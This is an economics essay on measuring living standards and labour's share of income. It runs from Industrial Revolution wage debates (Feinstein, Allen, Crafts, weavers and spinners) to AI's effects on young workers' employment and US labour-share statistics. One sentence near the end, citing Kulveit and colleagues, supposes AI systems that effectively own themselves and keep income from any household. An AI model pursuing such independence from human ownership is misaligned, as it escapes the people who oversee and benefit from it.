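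Most people share money with the people they live with, so household income is often a better guide to living standards than individual income. But it has to be adjusted for household size. If young adults can't afford to leave home, the average household has more earners and a higher income, even though nobody is earning more. Working time causes a similar problem, because hourly pay measures what an hour of work is worth, but workers have to live on their yearly pay. If hourly pay rises by 10% and hours fall by 30%, yearly pay falls by 23%.

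The mean can also change when the median does not. Suppose nine people earn 20 each and a tenth earns 100. If the tenth person's income doubles, the mean rises by 36%, from 28 to 38, and the median stays at 20. The median is the better guide to a typical person's income here, but it would also stay at 20 if two of the nine lost all their income.

### From 37% to less than 15%

Charles Feinstein, whose price index supported the pessimists, also corrected the income side of the calculation. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* he found that British workers' average real earnings rose by 37% between the 1780s and the 1850s, before adjusting for time out of work. He then asked how much of this gain reached the average working-class family.

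His first adjustment was for unemployment. A wage series records what a full week's work paid and leaves out the weeks when there was no work. This omission distorts measured income growth only if unemployment changes. If workers lose 5% of the year at both dates, their income grows as fast as their wages. If the loss rises from 5% to 10%, their income ends up about 5% lower than the wage series implies.

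The next adjustment was for dependants. Britain's population was growing quickly, and by the 1850s each worker's earnings had to support more people than in the 1780s. If each wage had to support 10% more people, for example, a 37% rise in earnings would be only a 25% rise per person. This adjustment is debatable, because some couples presumably wanted more children, and dividing income by the number of people it supports treats each child only as an expense.

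Feinstein also made a deduction for urban conditions. Workers who moved from a village to a factory town usually earned more, but part of the difference only compensated them for higher rents, dirt and disease. As more of the population moved, average earnings rose faster than living standards. Dirt and disease are hard to price, so this is probably the least certain of his corrections.

The remaining item was poor relief, the support that parishes gave to people who could not live on their earnings. It added substantially to many poor families' incomes, especially in the rural south, until Parliament tightened the rules in 1834, and a wage series does not show the income they lost.

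After all four adjustments, the gain for the average working-class family was less than 15%. Together the adjustments lower the mid-century figure by at least 16% (1.15 ÷ 1.37 = 0.84), and four reductions of a little over 4% each would be enough to do this.

Feinstein calculated the growth in real earnings with and without Ireland, which had been part of the United Kingdom since 1801 and contained about a third of its people in the early 1830s. Most wage series cover only Great Britain. By the mid-1830s, the gain in real earnings was 21% without Ireland and 13% with it. There is a good case for including Ireland, because many Irish families had lived partly by spinning and weaving at home and now had to compete with British mills. An analyst studying AI faces the same choice if software sold by an American company replaces call-centre workers in Manila, whose losses would not appear in any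 American series.

Including Ireland creates a different problem after 1845. The Great Famine killed about a million people there and drove at least another million abroad. Most of them had been very poor, so their deaths and emigration would have raised average income in the United Kingdom even if nobody who remained earned more.

### A day's pay and a year's income

Most long-run wage series for England start from day wages. To convert these to yearly incomes, historians have usually assumed that labourers worked 250 days a year in every century. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided this assumption by collecting 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year. These men often received board and lodging as well as cash. The paper values the board and lodging at the cost of Allen's "respectable" basket of food, clothing, fuel and rent, then measures each man's total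 income by the number of these baskets he could buy with it.

| Decade | Baskets per year, yearly contracts | Baskets per year, day wages × 250 | Days of work needed to match a yearly contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600s | 1.66 | 2.40 | 174 |
| 1770s | 2.62 | 2.16 | 303 |
| 1840s | 3.83 | 2.71 | 353 |

Between the 1600s and the 1770s, yearly incomes rose by 58% by the first measure and fell by 10% by the second. Humphries and Weisdorf therefore date the start of sustained growth to the late sixteenth century, more than two hundred years earlier than the day-wage series suggest. The first measure also shows a larger gain during industrialization, 46% from the 1770s to the 1840s compared with 25% by the second. GDP per head rose by about 41% over the same decades, so the gap between growth in output and growth in workers' incomes is much smaller by the first measure.

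The last column is yearly income divided by a day's pay. This assumes that men could move between the two kinds of contract, so a day labourer would have worked about as many days as he needed to match a yearly worker's income. Independent evidence supports the upward trend. Blanchard's figures, which the paper cites, include a medieval working year of 165 days, while Hans-Joachim Voth's research in court records suggests up to 330 days during the Industrial Revolution.

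The figure for the 1840s looks too high, however, because a working year of 353 days leaves only 12 days off, including Sundays. Men on yearly contracts may have been better paid than day labourers by then, or the basket may overstate the value of their board. The sample is also very small, with only 20 payments for the decade. Yearly contracts had become unusual too, falling by the paper's estimates from 46% of male wage earners in the late thirteenth century to around 16% by the middle of the nineteenth. The overall trend hardly changed when Humphries and Weisdorf assumed that day labourers earned between 5% and 25% more per year than men on yearly contracts. But this test does not cover the possibility that day labourers earned less, which would weaken the optimistic result for the 1840s.

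Even if the yearly figures are right, they measure welfare incompletely because they leave out how much time people spent working. About two-fifths of the rise in yearly income after the 1770s came from working more days and the rest from better pay per day. Whether the extra work made people better off depends on why they did it. The economic historian Jan de Vries argues that households chose to work more so they could buy new kinds of goods, which he calls an "industrious revolution". But workers may also have had more children to feed, or have lost other ways of making a living. Humphries and Weisdorf call this the key unanswered question.

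Analysts today should publish hourly pay, hours and yearly income side by side, because AI may well shorten working hours. A shorter week helps people who want one and can afford it, but hurts people who want full-time work and can find only 20 hours. Hourly pay alone does not show that loss.

### Weavers who kept their jobs and spinners who lost them

The cotton industry grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7–8% by 1811–13. In the 1780s and 1790s, spinning machines made yarn so cheap that hand-loom weavers, who turned it into cloth at home or in small workshops, had more work than they could do. Then power looms began to spread. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compares the weavers' weekly pay with that of cotton factory workers, using estimates by the statistician George Wood. The figures are in old pence (twelve to a shilling).

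| | Workers, 1806 | Weekly pay, 1806 | Workers, 1820 | Weekly pay, 1820 | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-loom weavers | 184,000 | 240d | 240,000 | 99d | −59% |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 121d | 126,000 | 124d | +2% |
| Both groups | 274,000 | 200d | 366,000 | 108d | −46% |

Average pay nearly halved across the whole industry, though it held steady in the factories. Economy-wide averages would not have shown this drop, since Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages were roughly flat from the late 1700s to 1820. If a group that makes up 4% of all earners loses half its income, the national average may fall by only about 2%.

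Employment figures would have been a misleading warning sign, because the number of weavers rose by 30% while their pay collapsed. Weavers stayed partly because they valued their independence and partly because they had few alternatives, as factories were not yet hiring on a large enough scale. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, weavers outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833.

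Wood's numbers need some care, because weavers were paid by the piece and their output varied. They also seem to have worked much longer as the rates fell. Accounts of the good years describe earning 40 shillings in a four-day week, while those of the 1830s describe six-day weeks of 14 to 16 hours a day. Wood's estimate for 1830 is 75d, or just over 6 shillings, a week. If all of this is right, a day's weaving paid about 90% less than it once had, and the weekly figures understate the decline. Much of the testimony came from weavers who wanted help from Parliament and had a reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same thing.

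The hand-spinners are a harder case because most of them never appeared in a wage series. Before the machines came, spinning wool, flax or cotton on a wheel was mostly women's work, and many women combined it with farm work and other jobs. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that spinning occupied about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the British population. His academic article, as quoted in the Financial Times, gives the share as nearly one in six women and children. By 1851, the factory jobs created directly by the new technology employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

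Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider turned to more than 200 written sources. The most useful is an 1834 survey in which a Poor Law commission asked parishes about local work. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. He also matched some of these parishes with places the writer Arthur Young had described around 1770. At that time, women could find work in all of the matched places, and more than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

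This comparison is persuasive because it covers the same places twice, but Young and the parish officers had different purposes. Officers answering questions about poverty may have stressed the lack of work. Other changes in the countryside could also have reduced women's employment, although several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

Acemoglu and Johnson give a more optimistic account, in which the boom in hand-loom weaving gave many displaced spinners other work and the harm came later, when weaving was mechanized. Both accounts could be true of different places. Weaving was expanding in the cotton districts, but a woman in Suffolk who had spun wool between harvests could not easily take up a loom in Lancashire. Schneider's account is the better guide to the country as a whole because its coverage is wider.

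The spinners also show why a man's wage is a poor substitute for a family's income. Suppose a labourer earns 10 shillings a week and his wife earns 3 from spinning. If his pay rises to 11.5 shillings and she loses her work, a series of men's wages shows a 15% gain while the family's income falls by 12%. Humphries and Weisdorf's men-only series has this limitation, as do most series in the standard-of-living debate.

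### How job losses can raise the average wage

When low-paid people lose their jobs, they drop out of the wage statistics and the average wage rises. Economists call this a composition effect. Suppose 50 people earn 10 and another 50 earn 30, so the average wage is 20. If 25 of the low-paid workers lose their jobs and nobody else's pay changes, the average rises to about 23.3.

| Who is counted | Before | After | Change |
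|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage of people with jobs | 20 | 23.3 | +17% |
| Average wage of the 75 who kept their jobs | 23.3 | 23.3 | 0% |
| Average earnings of all 100 people | 20 | 17.5 | −12.5% |

A government could announce the first figure, a 17% rise in average wages, and its arithmetic would be correct. Using the median instead does not solve the problem. Among people with jobs, the median rises from 20, the midpoint between the two groups, to 30. Among all 100 people, it stays at 20.

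A simple formula separates real pay rises from changes in who is working. If $s_g$ is the share of workers in group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's average wage, the change in the overall average between period 0 and period 1 is

$$\Delta \bar{w} = \sum_g s_{g0}\,\Delta w_g + \sum_g w_{g1}\,\Delta s_g$$

The first sum measures the changes in pay within each group, and the second measures the composition effect. In the example, the first sum is zero. The low-paid group's share of workers falls from a half to a third and the high-paid group's rises from a half to two-thirds, so the second sum is 30 × 1/6 − 10 × 1/6 ≈ 3.3, which is the whole increase.

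Composition also changes when firms stop hiring. If employers don't replace low-paid juniors who leave or are promoted, the average wage rises in the same way, even though nobody has been laid off. The people who lose out are those who would have been hired, and they don't appear in payroll records.

### Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

Something like this may be happening in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, rated by how far language models could help with or take over each occupation's tasks. They then compare employment across the groups since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

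Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The totals show very little of this. Employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Fortune (2026) reported that between April 2025 and April 2026, employment fell by 0.2% in the most exposed occupations and rose by 0.1% in the least exposed. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, likewise found that employment fell with exposure only among younger workers, suggesting that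 the effect on total unemployment has been slight so far.

Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' rate of leaving their jobs fell at least as much in AI-exposed occupations as elsewhere, while a gap in hiring opened after 2022. The decline in young people's employment is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

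Several results count against reading the full 19% as an effect of AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say themselves that their findings are descriptive:

- **Education.** Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. This gap shrinks to 9 points after an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation. The pandemic may have harmed graduates' education, in which case the smaller figure is better. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, and then the adjustment removes part of the effect it should measure.
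- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, and some of the later decline was a return to normal. By November 2022, however, their relative position was back to about its 2018–19 level, and it has fallen by roughly 17 points since.
- **Other data.** Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations.
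- **Remote work.** A study by Lambert and Schindler, based on online professional profiles and job postings, finds that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data.

The pattern also does not appear in every country. Population records in Finland show no systematic link between AI exposure and young people's employment, and Danish records show no effect on early-career earnings or hours in the first two years after ChatGPT's launch. The American decline in junior hiring is probably real, since several sources show it, but its size and cause are uncertain. The most serious reason to doubt its size is the difference between the payroll records and the government survey.

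The evidence on pay is more contested. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay trends between exposed and other occupations. Because hiring fewer juniors could distort the average, they also looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. These figures cover only base salaries, and firms could be cutting bonuses, overtime or shares instead.

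The investment firm Apollo reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on an analysis by Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, and Sania Edlich, based on data about how people use the chatbot Claude. They found slower wage growth in occupations exposed to AI and no change in employment. They suggested that companies were keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay, but slower wage growth alone cannot establish that. Apollo also has a financial interest in how investors see AI, and Slok had argued in May that there was no evidence of AI-related job losses.

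The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. In a hypothetical occupation where 10 of every 100 workers are juniors earning $50,000 and the other 90 earn $100,000, a 19% fall in the number of juniors reduces total employment by only 1.9%, which is easy to miss or describe as no change. Average pay rises by 0.9%, although nobody has had a raise. This composition effect would make wage growth in exposed occupations look slightly better than it was for the workers who remained, so it cannot explain Apollo's result. The ADP data show slower pay growth among stayers, which is consistent with Apollo's figures, though the ADP differences are small.

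### Following the same people

Tracking individuals removes much of the composition effect, but the result depends on which individuals are tracked. In the example of the 100 workers, a panel of employees who stay in their jobs would show no change, while a panel of everyone who had a job at the start would record the 25 losses. Neither would detect a fall in hiring, because neither includes people such as a 22-year-old who has never found a job.

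The list should therefore come from the population. A statistical office could take everyone who turned 22 in 2018 and everyone who turned 22 in 2023, and link each person to tax and benefit records for the next three years, entering a zero for anyone without earnings. Suppose 80 of every 100 people in the older group have jobs at 25, paying 30 on average, and 70 of every 100 in the younger group have jobs paying 32 on average. The average wage is 7% higher in the younger group, but average earnings per person, including those with no earnings, are 7% lower, at 22.4 compared with 24.

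A person with no recorded earnings may be looking for work, studying, raising a child, living abroad or working for cash. Tax records don't show which, so the office would also need to survey a sample of these people. It should make a particular effort to find those who stop answering, since people who have lost a job or moved in with relatives may be the hardest to reach. The data should also include self-employed people. The hand-loom weavers were paid by the piece, and a modern translator who loses clients to AI may keep working for less without becoming unemployed.

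Earnings and state payments should be reported separately. If the government paid 10 a year to each of the 25 people who lost their jobs, average income across all 100 people would return to 20, but average earnings would remain at 17.5. Average income is the better guide to what people can buy, while average earnings show how much of their income still depends on someone wanting their work.

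## Tracking who receives the output

The labour share is total pay for work, including benefits such as employers' pension contributions, divided by the value of output. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital and land as profits, interest and rent. Average earnings, by contrast, show what workers are paid but not how that compares with what they produce.

If $w$ is the average money wage, $L$ the number of workers, $p$ the price of output and $Y$ the quantity of output, the labour share is

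$$LS = \frac{wL}{pY} = \frac{w/p}{Y/L}$$

The second form shows that the labour share falls whenever output per worker grows faster than wages, with wages measured against the price of what workers produce. This can happen even while wages are rising. If output triples from 100 to 300 while the labour share falls from 60% to 25%, total wages still rise by a quarter, from 60 to 75, while all other income rises more than fivefold, from 40 to 225.

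The effect on a typical worker depends on how many people share the wage bill of 75. If the workforce stays the same size, average pay rises by 25%. If a third of the jobs disappear, average pay for the remaining workers rises by 88%. If the population grows by 40%, the wage bill per person falls by 11%. Labor's share can also rise while total pay falls. For example, if output drops from 100 to 80 and the share rises from 60% to 65%, the wage bill shrinks from 60 to 52.

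### Engels' pause

The best-known case of pay falling behind output is Engels' pause. Allen finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. He estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. The pause then ended, and from 1840 to 1900 Allen finds that output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

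Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. The new technology made workers more productive only if somebody paid for machines, and the growing towns needed houses and roads. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, which means that if capital became 10% more expensive relative to labour, employers would use only about 2% less of it per worker. Because capital was scarce and employers could not easily substitute labour for it, its owners received a larger share of income.

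Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so the money for investment had to come from capitalists, who saved about 20% of their profits, and from landowners, who saved about 14% of their rents. Profits therefore had to rise before investment could. Investment grew from about 6% of GDP in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By the mid-19th century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity.

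Allen tested this account by simulating the economy. When he removed population growth, the lag in wages almost disappeared, because investors no longer had to equip so many new workers. When he removed the productivity growth, neither inequality nor output per worker rose. The simulation reproduces the timing of the pause well, but it cannot show that labour's share fell, because Allen fitted the model to a fall in that share between 1770 and 1860.

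### Crafts's reply

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output but denies that their share of income fell. He first corrects two growth figures. Allen's own sources and method give output growth of 39%, not 46%. Real wage growth is 12% with Feinstein's cost-of-living index but 18% with the index Allen preferred. Together, the corrections reduce the gap between output growth and wage growth from 34 percentage points to 21.

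His larger objection is about which prices to divide wages by. Workers compare their wages with the prices of what they buy, while employers compare wages with the prices of what they sell, and the labour share depends on the employers' comparison. Crafts therefore deflated the same money earnings separately with a cost-of-living index and with the GDP deflator, which covers everything produced in the country, including exports.

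| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Change |
|---|---|
| Output per worker | +38% |
| Earnings relative to the cost of living | +21% |
| Earnings relative to the price of output | +44% |

The two wage measures differ so much because British factories exported cotton cloth that became cheaper every year, while their workers spent most of their wages on food. Between 1801 and 1840, the imports that a given quantity of British exports could buy fell by 44%. Even if employers paid out the same share of their revenue in wages as before, those wages would buy little more bread.

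The choice of price index determines whether the labour share rises or falls. Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8% in 1800. By 1840, output per worker had grown by 26.5% and earnings relative to the price of output by 34.2%, so the share rises to 55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.265, or 59.2%. Earnings relative to the cost of living grew by 16.3%, and using that figure in the same formula gives 51.3%. Allen had to use the cost of living because nobody had yet published a suitable GDP deflator.

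| Estimates of the labour share | About 1800 | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, *Engels' pause* | 55.8% | 49.0% (1840) | 44.4% (1860) |
| Allen's later estimates from social tables | 56.6% (1798) | 56.6% (1846) | 55.1% (1867) |
| Clark | 57.7% | 64.5% (1840) | 65.1% (1860) |
| Crafts | 55.8% | 59.2% (1840) | 60.2% (1860) |

Allen had foreseen part of this objection. He calculated labour's share entirely in current money, which needs no deflator, and found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The result depends on his figure for property income in 1801, which came from estimates based on tax returns. Clark argues that those estimates allow too little for tax evasion. If he is right, labour's share in 1801 was lower than Allen found and fell less afterwards, or not at all.

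The strongest evidence against a large fall is Allen's own later estimates, which show almost no change. They use social tables, in which contemporaries listed the number of families in each class and their incomes. Crafts's figures jump from 59.2% in 1840 to 65.3% in 1850 and return to 60.2% in 1860, which suggests a margin of error of several points, so a small fall remains possible. Crafts is probably right about the share, and Allen is right that real wages rose little for decades.

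Profits rose as a share of income, but in Crafts's figures the increase came out of landowners' share. Between 1770 and 1860, capital's share rose from 17.2% to 31.3%, while land's fell from 21.8% to 8.5%.

Crafts himself argues that wages grew slowly because there was little output growth to share. Output per worker rose by less than 0.4% a year before 1830. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year between 1800 and 1830, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making together employed just 13.4% of workers. The population was also growing quickly. Crafts estimates from earlier centuries that population growth on that scale would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820, but they rose by 12%.

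### The quarrel in 2026

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) sides with Crafts. It uses the GDP deflator to argue that employers paid reasonably fairly, and attributes the high price of food to war and to tariffs on imported grain. Allen had treated such events as incidental, because his model produced the pause without them. Robert Atkinson's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) uses the evidence of slow productivity growth to argue against people who expect AI to enrich only its owners. Rinehart's *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (2026) points out that British GDP grew by 2.3% a year at its fastest, about the same as American GDP since 2000. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by 0.92% a year between 1830 and 1860, so much of the British growth came from having more workers.

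Allen's version still has supporters, and an article in the December 2025 issue of the IMF's magazine retells it. In Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* (2026), an essay on whether the pause will recur, Li Jia and Zhang Dandan apply his model to AI. They see a similar shortage at the start, this time of computing power and electricity, though it may be shorter because modern financial markets can raise money faster than Victorian mill owners could. In Allen's model, more machines eventually made workers more valuable because people had to run the machines. Li and Zhang doubt that this will happen again automatically. AI that replaces workers would not have this effect, although AI that helps them might.

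If Crafts is right, the Industrial Revolution is less reassuring than those who agree with him suggest, because it offers no example of a technology that quickly raised output and cut labour's share. It therefore cannot show how such an episode would end. The Economist concedes that AI could be the first such technology, and would expect the signs to be American GDP per person growing by more than 2.5% a year, weak real wages, a jump in profits and heavy job losses in many industries.

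### Three American labour shares

Kulveit and colleagues cite an American labour share of around 60%. The latest official figure, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in September 2026, is 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The two figures measure different things, so most of the gap could exist even if nothing had changed. A third series gives a figure lower than both.

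| Labour share | Whose pay counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% (Penn World Table, cited by Kulveit and colleagues) | Employees, plus an estimate for the self-employed | GDP |
| 52.8%, second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Employees, plus the hours of the self-employed valued at employees' hourly pay | Output of nonfarm businesses |
| 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 (Commerce Department) | Employees only | Gross domestic income |

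The 52.8% figure is a share of the current-dollar value added of nonfarm businesses, as Nordqvist explains in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (2026). This leaves out government, where pay makes up most of measured output, so a series that includes government will tend to show a higher labour share. The 49.6% figure is a share of gross domestic income, which is GDP measured by adding up incomes. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of gross domestic income.

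Only changes within one series are informative, so plotting 60% for the past and 52.8% for today would show a spurious fall of about seven points. The Bureau's own series has fallen for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the "remarkably stable" share that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Recent quarters need some caution because the Bureau revises them. It first put the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1%, as Hiring Lab reported, and then lowered it to 53.7%, according to Quartz (2026). That 0.4-point revision is nearly half the size of the 0.9-point fall in the following quarter.

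The labour share probably fell again in the third quarter. It equals unit labour cost (hourly pay divided by output per hour) divided by the price of output. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. If the price of business output rose at 3% a year, for example, the share would have dropped by about another half a percentage point.

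### Freelancers, worn-out chips and pay in shares

A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her van and tools, and nobody records the split. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which employees receive 50, the self-employed receive 10, and owners of companies and property receive 40.

| Treatment of self-employed income | Labour share |
|---|---|
| None of it counts as pay | 50% |
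| It divides in the same proportion as other income | 56% |
| All of it counts as pay | 60% |

The Bureau's rule credits the self-employed with employees' average hourly pay, so it can miss a fall in their earnings during an AI transition. If AI halves what freelance translators can charge and they work the same hours, the rule still credits them with the same labour income, and their loss appears as a fall in business profits. Historical estimates rest on similar assumptions. Allen raised manual workers' earnings by a constant 14% to represent everybody who worked, then treated whatever was left after wages and rents as profit, so any underestimate of wages would overstate profits by the same amount.

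GDP is a gross figure, so it includes output that only makes up for depreciation, the value that buildings and equipment lose each year. Suppose output is 100, pay is 55 and depreciation is 15. The gross labour share is 55%, and the net share, which subtracts depreciation from output, is 55 ÷ 85, or 65%. If pay then falls to 53 and depreciation rises to 20, the gross share falls to 53% while the net share rises to 66%. This could easily happen in an AI boom, because chips lose their value much faster than factories do. The net share is better for judging how spendable income is divided, while the gross share measures how much of all economic activity, including replacing chips, goes to pay.

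Pay in stock can hide a fall in most workers' share of output. American national accounts generally count stock awards and most stock options as wages when employees take ownership of the stock or exercise the options. If an engineer is awarded stock worth $100,000 and it is worth $400,000 when she takes ownership, the accounts record $400,000 of pay. A stock market boom at a few AI companies could therefore hold up the national labour share while the share going to most workers fell. An analyst can check for this by recalculating the labour share without the highest-paid 1% of workers.

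### Why the American share has fallen

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that AI did not cause most of the fall in workers' share of income. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Daco's view that the productivity gains behind the fall came from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restrained hiring, and that AI has so far mainly concentrated those gains in fewer firms. The timing supports him, because the decline began decades ago, too early for chatbots to have started it. AI could still have contributed to the latest drop. Daco also sees no reason why the share should stop falling at 50%.

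The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for workers, blames employers' power for labor's falling share. Its *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024) argues that policy decisions weakened unions and let inflation erode the minimum wage, and that technology had little to do with slow wage growth. On this account, the falling share is evidence that workers have lost influence, though governments could reverse the causes. GDN Online also blames globalization, which moved relatively well-paid manufacturing jobs abroad.

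Another explanation looks at government borrowing. It comes from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, whom Market Monetarist's *The Forgotten Greenspan Rule* revisits to make sense of American profits, which have risen by 76% after tax since the end of 2019 while GDP in current dollars has risen by 48%. Kalecki's equation follows from the way national accounts add up:

$$\text{profits after tax} = \text{investment} + \text{government deficit} + \text{net exports} + \text{spending out of profits} - \text{saving out of wages}$$

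A government that spends more than it taxes puts money into the private sector, and some of it ends up as profit. Investment also raises profits, because when a company buys a data centre, the builder books the revenue at once while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Imported chips reduce this effect. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show that deficits or data centres caused the rise in profits. But it suggests that part of the fall in labour's share could reverse when borrowing and construction slow down.

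An analyst could test these explanations against each other by comparing industries. If weak bargaining is the main cause, labour's share should also have fallen in industries that automated little. If automation is the main cause, the fall should be largest where output per worker grew fastest. An effect of AI should appear after 2022, mainly in firms that use it heavily. More than one explanation could be true, and their relative importance is still unclear.

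### An AI share of GDP

Income from AI is currently counted in capital's share, along with income from warehouses, oil wells and rented flats. Kulveit and colleagues propose reporting it separately, as an "AI share of GDP" beside labour and capital. One way to calculate it is to take the income AI companies have left after paying suppliers and staff, and add an estimate for firms that run AI on their own machines.

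Suppose a law firm receives 40 from its clients. It pays 20 to its staff and 10 to an AI company, and keeps 10. The AI company pays 2 to its engineers and 3 for electricity, and keeps 5. To keep the example simple, the power station employs nobody.

| Recipient | Income | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Labour: lawyers and engineers | 22 | 55% |
| AI | 5 | 12.5% |
| Other capital: law firm and power station | 13 | 32.5% |
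| **Total** | **40** | **100%** |

An analyst could easily count some of this twice. Using the AI company's sales of 10 would double the AI share to 25%, because those sales include the engineers' pay and the electricity. Adding the law firm's "AI-enabled" sales would bring the total to 50, or 125% of all output. Double counting also occurs if the analyst includes the AI company's profit in both capital's share and AI's, or adds spending on new data centres to the income of the firms that build them.

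Some of the law firm's profit of 10 may exist only because AI made its lawyers more productive, but the table assigns that profit to the law firm because the firm received it. An estimate of how much output would disappear without AI would be larger than the amount the table assigns to AI. It could not be added to the shares of labour and capital, because output that needs both a lawyer and an AI system would disappear if either were removed, and so would be counted twice.

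A more serious limitation is that AI's share of income depends on AI's price as well as the work it does. If competition cut the law firm's AI bill from 10 to 1, AI's share would fall below 2.5%, even if AI did the same work. AI could therefore take over most tasks in an economy while its share of income stayed small and kept shrinking. The AI share should be published next to a measure of the work AI does, such as the proportion of legal documents it drafts.

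For now, every dollar in the AI share belongs to a company and, through it, to people. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems could effectively own themselves. The income of those systems would then reach no household, but national accounts that divide income only into labor and capital would still record it as a return to capital.

### Consumption and ownership

The labour share is the fraction of the economy's income that people earn by working. Household consumption as a share of GDP, around 70% in the United States, measures how much of the economy's output goes to households. If the labour share falls and the consumption share holds steady, households are making up the difference from dividends, state payments, borrowing or savings. Firms then need fewer workers but still have to sell to people. If both shares fall for many years, the economy is producing a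 shrinking share of its output for households.

The consumption share also has weaknesses. In the American accounts it includes medical care that insurers and the government pay for, so households do not choose everything in it. It can hold steady only because a few rich households spend more. Comparing it between countries is not very informative either. China's share is only around 40%, largely because of high saving and investment, and it was low long before modern AI. Changes within one country are more useful, especially alongside separate figures for low-, middle- and high-income households.

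Whether a falling labour share makes most people poorer depends on who owns the capital. Suppose the economy whose output triples has ten households with equal wages.

| Who owns the capital | Income of each of nine households | Change | Income of the tenth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten equally | 10 → 30 | +200% | 10 → 30 | +200% |
| The tenth owns 90% | 6.4 → 10 | +55% | 42 → 210 | +400% |
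| The tenth owns everything | 6 → 7.5 | +25% | 46 → 232.5 | +405% |

The labour share falls from 60% to 25% in every row. American share ownership is much closer to the second row than the first, since the richest tenth of households own most of the country's corporate shares. Two useful figures to track are the share of capital income going to the poorer half of households and the proportion of the median household's income that comes from capital. Both should include pension funds, through which many people own shares without thinking of themselves as investors.

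People can receive income from capital without controlling it. A nurse whose pension fund owns shares in an AI company benefits from its profits, but the fund's managers cast the votes. Some founders hold shares with extra votes, which let them control a company while owning a small part of it. Ownership could become widespread enough to protect most people's incomes while control stayed with a few hundred executives and fund managers, so a second series should record who holds the votes.

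### What a falling share reveals

A falling labour share alone does not show whether people are better or worse off. In the tripling economy everybody gained while the share fell, but the same fall in an economy that had stopped growing would cut the wage bill by 58%. To judge welfare, an analyst also needs to know how fast output is growing, how many people depend on wages and what prices they pay.

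The share is a better indicator of influence. Workers who receive a quarter of output instead of 60% have less money to spend relative to everyone else, and employers may need them less. But low pay does not always mean workers are dispensable. Poorly paid miners could still shut down an economy that ran on coal, and a share that fell because unions had weakened might recover if workers organized again. The share could also stay high after workers had lost their influence, for example if the law required firms to keep well-paid staff who approved whatever an AI system recommended.

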